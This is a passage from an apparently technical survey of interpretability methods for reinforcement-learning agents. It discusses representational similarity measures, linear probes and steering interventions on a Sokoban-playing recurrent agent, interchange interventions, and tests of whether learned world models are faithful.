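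This problem largely comes from testing only four headings. Rotating the code moves each pair of headings to another pair with the same angle between them. If the reference depends only on this angle, the average over all pairs stays the same. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved this for a related measure of mismatch and found that the measure was nearly constant with 100 headings.

### Drift during training

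Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained networks to reproduce two-dimensional inputs with no preferred direction. Networks with four hidden neurons learned the ring code. As training continued, $\varphi$ kept drifting and the similarity matrix changed with it. The researchers used weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but this penalty doesn't favor any value of $\varphi$ because the weights are equally large at all of them.

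More neurons should reduce the problem. If each neuron still responds to half of all directions, and the number of neurons $n$ is a multiple of four, the largest variation in normalized similarity is

$$\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

(with the angle in radians). This is 0.5 for 4 neurons and 0.02 for 16. However, narrower responses make the variation larger, and a large layer may not use all its neurons independently. When networks with 15 hidden neurons trained on one example at a time, the neurons lined up in four directions and the code kept drifting. With batches of 100, the neurons stayed spread out unless the researchers added a penalty on activity, which silenced all but four of them.

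The effect also appeared with images. The researchers trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Among those with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two images 25 degrees apart depended on $\varphi$, but the reconstruction error didn't (correlation 0.03). CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their $\varphi$ grew. The correlation was −0.91, or −0.56 when the similarity matrices weren't normalized first. Subtracting the influence of the input, as Cui and colleagues recommend, can't remove this dependence, because the amount subtracted is the same for every $\varphi$.

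### Comparing seeds in symmetric mazes and games

Many mazes and games have mirror symmetries, and DQNs seem to learn some of them. Suppose two training runs of the same agent start from different random seeds, and the first run's activations in any state equal the second run's activations in the mirrored state. Both agents can play equally well, but a direct comparison of their hidden layers may give a low score.

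Their scores against a bisimulation metric are the same if we include every state. The metric doesn't usually merge mirror images, but it does satisfy

$$d\big(g_s(s),g_s(t)\big)=d(s,t),$$

because mirroring both states relabels their actions in the same way and leaves the largest difference over actions unchanged. The scores can still differ if we test both agents on a sample that contains one side of the maze and not the other, or if the reference itself lacks the symmetry. If two equally good agents get different scores over all states against a symmetric reference, mirroring alone can't be the explanation. Differently stretched layers could be.

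We also need to check that the agents act alike by comparing their Q-values or action probabilities over the same states. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes PPO experiments in which agents that had a narrow layer and were initialized to prefer different actions also developed different interference between features. A difference between seeds may therefore reflect different policies.

Studies should report the score and return of each of several seeds, and state which transformations the measure ignores. For the pairwise correlation, these include rotating the layer, scaling it as a whole and adding a constant vector, but not rescaling single neurons. The spread between seeds may depend on the training tasks. Outside reinforcement learning, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that networks trained on more tasks at once had more similar representations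 across seeds. With two tasks, CKA between seeds was at least 0.89.

### When the differences matter

Networks with the same outputs but different similarity matrices are not equivalent when there is noise in their weights. In the three-state task, tripling one neuron made the variable part of the error 4.6 times as large, which could matter if someone rounds the weights to save memory.

The similarity matrix also affects what the network learns next. If we train only the output weights, one step of gradient descent on an action's Q-value in state $s$ changes that action's Q-value in another state $s'$ by

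$$\Delta Q(s')=\eta\,\big(\text{target}-Q(s)\big)\;h(s)\cdot h(s'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the layer that stores the Q-values, an update in $s_1$ changes the value in $s_2$ by 20% as much as in $s_1$ itself, and the value in $s_3$ by 80% as much. After we triple the second neuron, these figures are 69% and 154%. The agent starts with the same Q-values but learns a changed task along a different path.

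The evidence from trained agents is weaker. The transfer experiments by Halvagal and colleagues are consistent with the objection but show only a correlation.

Stretching a hidden layer with an invertible matrix discards no information, so a new linear output layer can eventually learn the same functions from the stretched layer as from the original. But *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that models can agree on one task while discarding different information that the task doesn't need. These models may differ permanently in what they can learn later without retraining their hidden layers.

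Linear regression can help separate these cases. We predict one agent's activations from the other's, then do the reverse. If the layers differ only by an invertible matrix, both predictions are perfect. If one layer has lost information that the other kept, the prediction fails in one direction. Braun and colleagues found that hidden layers that also carried irrelevant inputs predicted task-specific layers well, but not the other way around. The test is limited because good predictions also occurred between networks that computed different functions, and predictions between two ring codes 45 degrees apart would fail in both directions even though neither code has lost any information about the heading.

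## Testing whether an agent uses an abstraction: probes and interventions in Sokoban

To find out whether an agent acts on a difference that its layers represent, we have to change the activations and watch what the agent does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The puzzle, the agent and the concepts

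In their version of Sokoban, the agent moves around an 8 by 8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent convolutional network. Each of its three main layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times per move, in steps called ticks. The numbers carry over to the next move, so they serve as the agent's memory. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new puzzles. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway, by forming sequences of future actions and judging them by their predicted consequences.

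They guessed that such a plan would consist of answers to two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto it?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers only know them once the episode is over. A reference abstraction, by contrast, depends only on the task. An agent with a bad plan could still get a perfect score if its layers contained that plan.

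### Reading the plan with linear probes

A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score and picks the highest. If $g$ is the vector of 32 activations at a square, the score is

$$l_k=w_k^{\mathsf T}g,$$

where training sets the vector $w_k$. Such a probe has only 160 parameters, which makes it unlikely that the probe works out the route by itself. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

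The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each answer, F1 combines precision $P$ (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) with recall $R$ (how many of the squares with that answer it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible answer with equal weight, so rare answers count as much as common ones. In the parcel-sorting example, a probe for leaks on the layer that stores only addresses would always predict "no leak". Its accuracy would be 99%, but its macro F1 would be 0.50.

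The table gives macro F1 for probes trained on the activations at one square and for probes trained on the activations at that square and the eight squares around it. The last row is for probes trained on the raw observation.

| Input to the probe | Agent's next step: one square | Agent's next step: 3 by 3 | Next box push: one square | Next box push: 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
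| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single raw square shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The 3 by 3 baseline is harder to beat, but the network's layers still score far above it. Adding the neighboring squares about doubles the baseline scores but raises the scores from the network's activations much less, which suggests the network stores the answer for a square mostly at that square. An untrained DRC would be a stricter baseline, since its convolutions already mix information from different parts of the board.

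Bush and colleagues also tested and rejected a rival idea, that the agent stores a list of actions such as "left in two steps, up in three". Probes for these actions did only somewhat better than probes on the raw observation, even though the action probes covered the whole board and had 64 times as many parameters.

### Watching the plan change

The decoded answers for all squares form a map of arrows, which the researchers could watch change from tick to tick. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one puzzle, the agent at first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way. Over the next ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked.

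When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions better. The extra time also helped it solve puzzles. In one set, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target seals off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three moves of standing still when it was 14. We would expect this if the agent has to extend a path backward through the corridor before it can detect that the push would block it.

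### Rerouting the agent

None of this shows that the arrows guide the agent. They could be a by-product of some other process that chooses the actions. To test this, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own vector to the activations at chosen squares:

$$g' = g+w_k.$$

The researchers built puzzles with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent, or the box, had set off that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

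| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly do more than disturb the network. But the random vectors also succeeded surprisingly often, and their results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points between repetitions. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes push the agent off it. The 200 puzzles of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of only 25 designs.

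A further experiment makes it less likely that the interventions only damage good play. Without extra thinking time, the agent failed all 200 puzzles in a set similar to the corridor puzzles, but adding the right vectors let it solve puzzles from this set. The same kind of intervention can therefore make the agent play worse or better, depending on the plan it inserts.

### Readable information with little effect

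The layer with the most accurate probe isn't always the layer where interventions work best. One-square probes for box pushes were most accurate in layer 2, but interventions on the box's route worked best in layer 3. In another DRC, with nine layers and one tick per move, probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but intervening in layer 6 had a much greater effect on the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that this agent represents its box plan in several layers but alters it in only one.

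Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar agent and found a reason probes can mislead. The agent has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 that hold planned paths, many of them for a single direction of movement. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to there being more path channels.

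They then tried to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 ordinary game situations. Changing the channels for box movement worked in 86.3% of cases, and using a probe for box movement worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Both agent-movement figures are lower because the tests included cases where the agent was pushing a box, and the channels for its own movement matter only when it isn't. These figures aren't comparable with Bush and colleagues' success rates, which count complete solutions in specially designed puzzles.

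Information that a probe can read may affect behavior even less in other systems. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary check on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The researchers took activations from a run with a different target and inserted them into the original run. Although a probe could read the target from the activations, the robot's action moved toward the action for the different target in only 37 of 100 examples.

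Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation of something if we can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if changing the pattern changes behavior in the expected way. The arrows in Sokoban meet both conditions.

### What probes add to distances

A probe can find a feature that accounts for too little variance to affect the distances much, such as the hard feature in the earlier layer with one strong and one weak neuron. Stretching a layer can change the pairwise correlation, but a linear probe can still find the feature.

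Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe to detect it. Bush and colleagues had good candidates because Sokoban takes place on a grid and each move affects only nearby squares. We can compare an agent's layers with a bisimulation metric without guessing a concept, as long as we know the rewards and transition probabilities.

Probes are also poorly suited to showing what a layer has discarded. Like mutual information, they don't penalize a layer for keeping too much. If we train a linear probe to read an irrelevant detail, such as the color of a house, and it fails, the layer may have discarded the color or may store it in a nonlinear form.

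### Swapping the activations of bisimilar states

Interventions can test an abstraction more directly. If an agent treats two bisimilar states as the same, we should be able to run it in one, insert activations from the other, and see no change in behavior. If we do this with two states that require different actions, the behavior should change to match the inserted state. Both tests are necessary, because activations that have no effect on the agent's behavior would pass the first.

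Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses it to check whether a simple causal model describes what a network does. The researcher makes corresponding swaps in the causal model and the network and compares their outputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

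In an ordinary DQN without memory or connections that skip layers, swapping a whole layer tells us nothing new. The later layers then receive exactly what they would have received in the other state, so the output is the one the network gives there anyway. A useful test has to swap only part of the layer. For a direction $u$ of length 1, we can replace just the component along $u$ in state $s$ with the one from state $t$:

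$$h'=h(s)+u\,\big(u\cdot h(t)-u\cdot h(s)\big).$$

The test result depends on which direction we choose. Suppose the firefighting robot that memorizes its houses has four neurons, one each for a burning red, a burning blue, an intact red and an intact blue house. It sprays water if the first two neurons add up to more than 0.5. If we swap only the first neuron between the burning red house and the burning blue one, the red house's activations change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0), so the robot doesn't spray and fails the test. But if we swap the component along $u=(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ instead, nothing changes, and inserting the component from an intact house stops the robot from spraying. The robot now passes both halves of the test, although it may not respond correctly to a green house.

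We should therefore choose the direction using some states and run the test on others. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) similarly warns that a successful test is weaker evidence under some ways of matching a network to a simpler model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control swaps with unrelated activations. It also notes that other parts may contribute to the behavior even if a swap succeeds, and that the swapped part may still matter if the swap fails.

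The DRC would be a good subject because its layers receive the current board at every tick in addition to their memory, so swapping the whole memory doesn't by itself determine the output. A bisimilar pair could be two puzzles that differ only in whether a walled-off square is empty or filled. Swapping the agent's memories between these puzzles partway through should leave its route unchanged. For the contrasting pair, a wall could block the short route in only one of the puzzles. With the memory from the blocked puzzle, the agent should at least set off along the long route in the open one. The effect might fade as the agent revises its plan over later ticks, so we may need to repeat the swap at each step.

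No published study appears to run this test on a reinforcement learning agent with pairs chosen by bisimilarity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses the closest method, replacing a robot policy's activations throughout one episode with those recorded in another. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, the current observation is not a Markov state. For such agents, the pairs would have to be bisimilar histories.

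In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) change the state instead of the activations. They alter one detail of a scene in the survival game Crafter and record how a PPO agent's value estimate changes. They conclude that the value function contains a model of the game. Their method shows which details affect the estimate, but not which layer discards the others.

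### Testing more than the next action

A swap test that records only actions or Q-values can't distinguish a bisimulation abstraction from a Q*-irrelevance abstraction. In the five-state task, A and D have the same value but lead to different futures. Swapping their activations would leave the output of an accurate value network unchanged, whether or not the layer distinguishes them. To detect the difference, we would also need to test what the layer predicts about later states and rewards.

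In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) apply the later-state part of this test to agents that learn an explicit model of their environment. They encode the current state, let the model predict several steps ahead, and compare the result with the encoding of the state the same actions actually lead to. If the model is faithful, the two agree. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider relate this condition to both MDP homomorphisms and causal abstraction, but theirs is stricter because the encoding must preserve the full state.

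In tests on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three kinds of agent, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even when their predictions were poor. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction quality were essentially uncorrelated across tasks (correlation of −0.11).

Probes can miss this failure completely. When the researchers added noise to the predicted transitions but left the encoding intact, probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the predictions and the reward got worse. The researchers learned more from an intervention in which they removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and values and choose actions, and planned with its learned transitions alone. Where those transitions were accurate, the reduced agent did as well as the original. In two of the three tasks, agents trained on images had very inaccurate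 transitions, and their rewards dropped sharply. The removed parts had therefore been compensating for a poor model.
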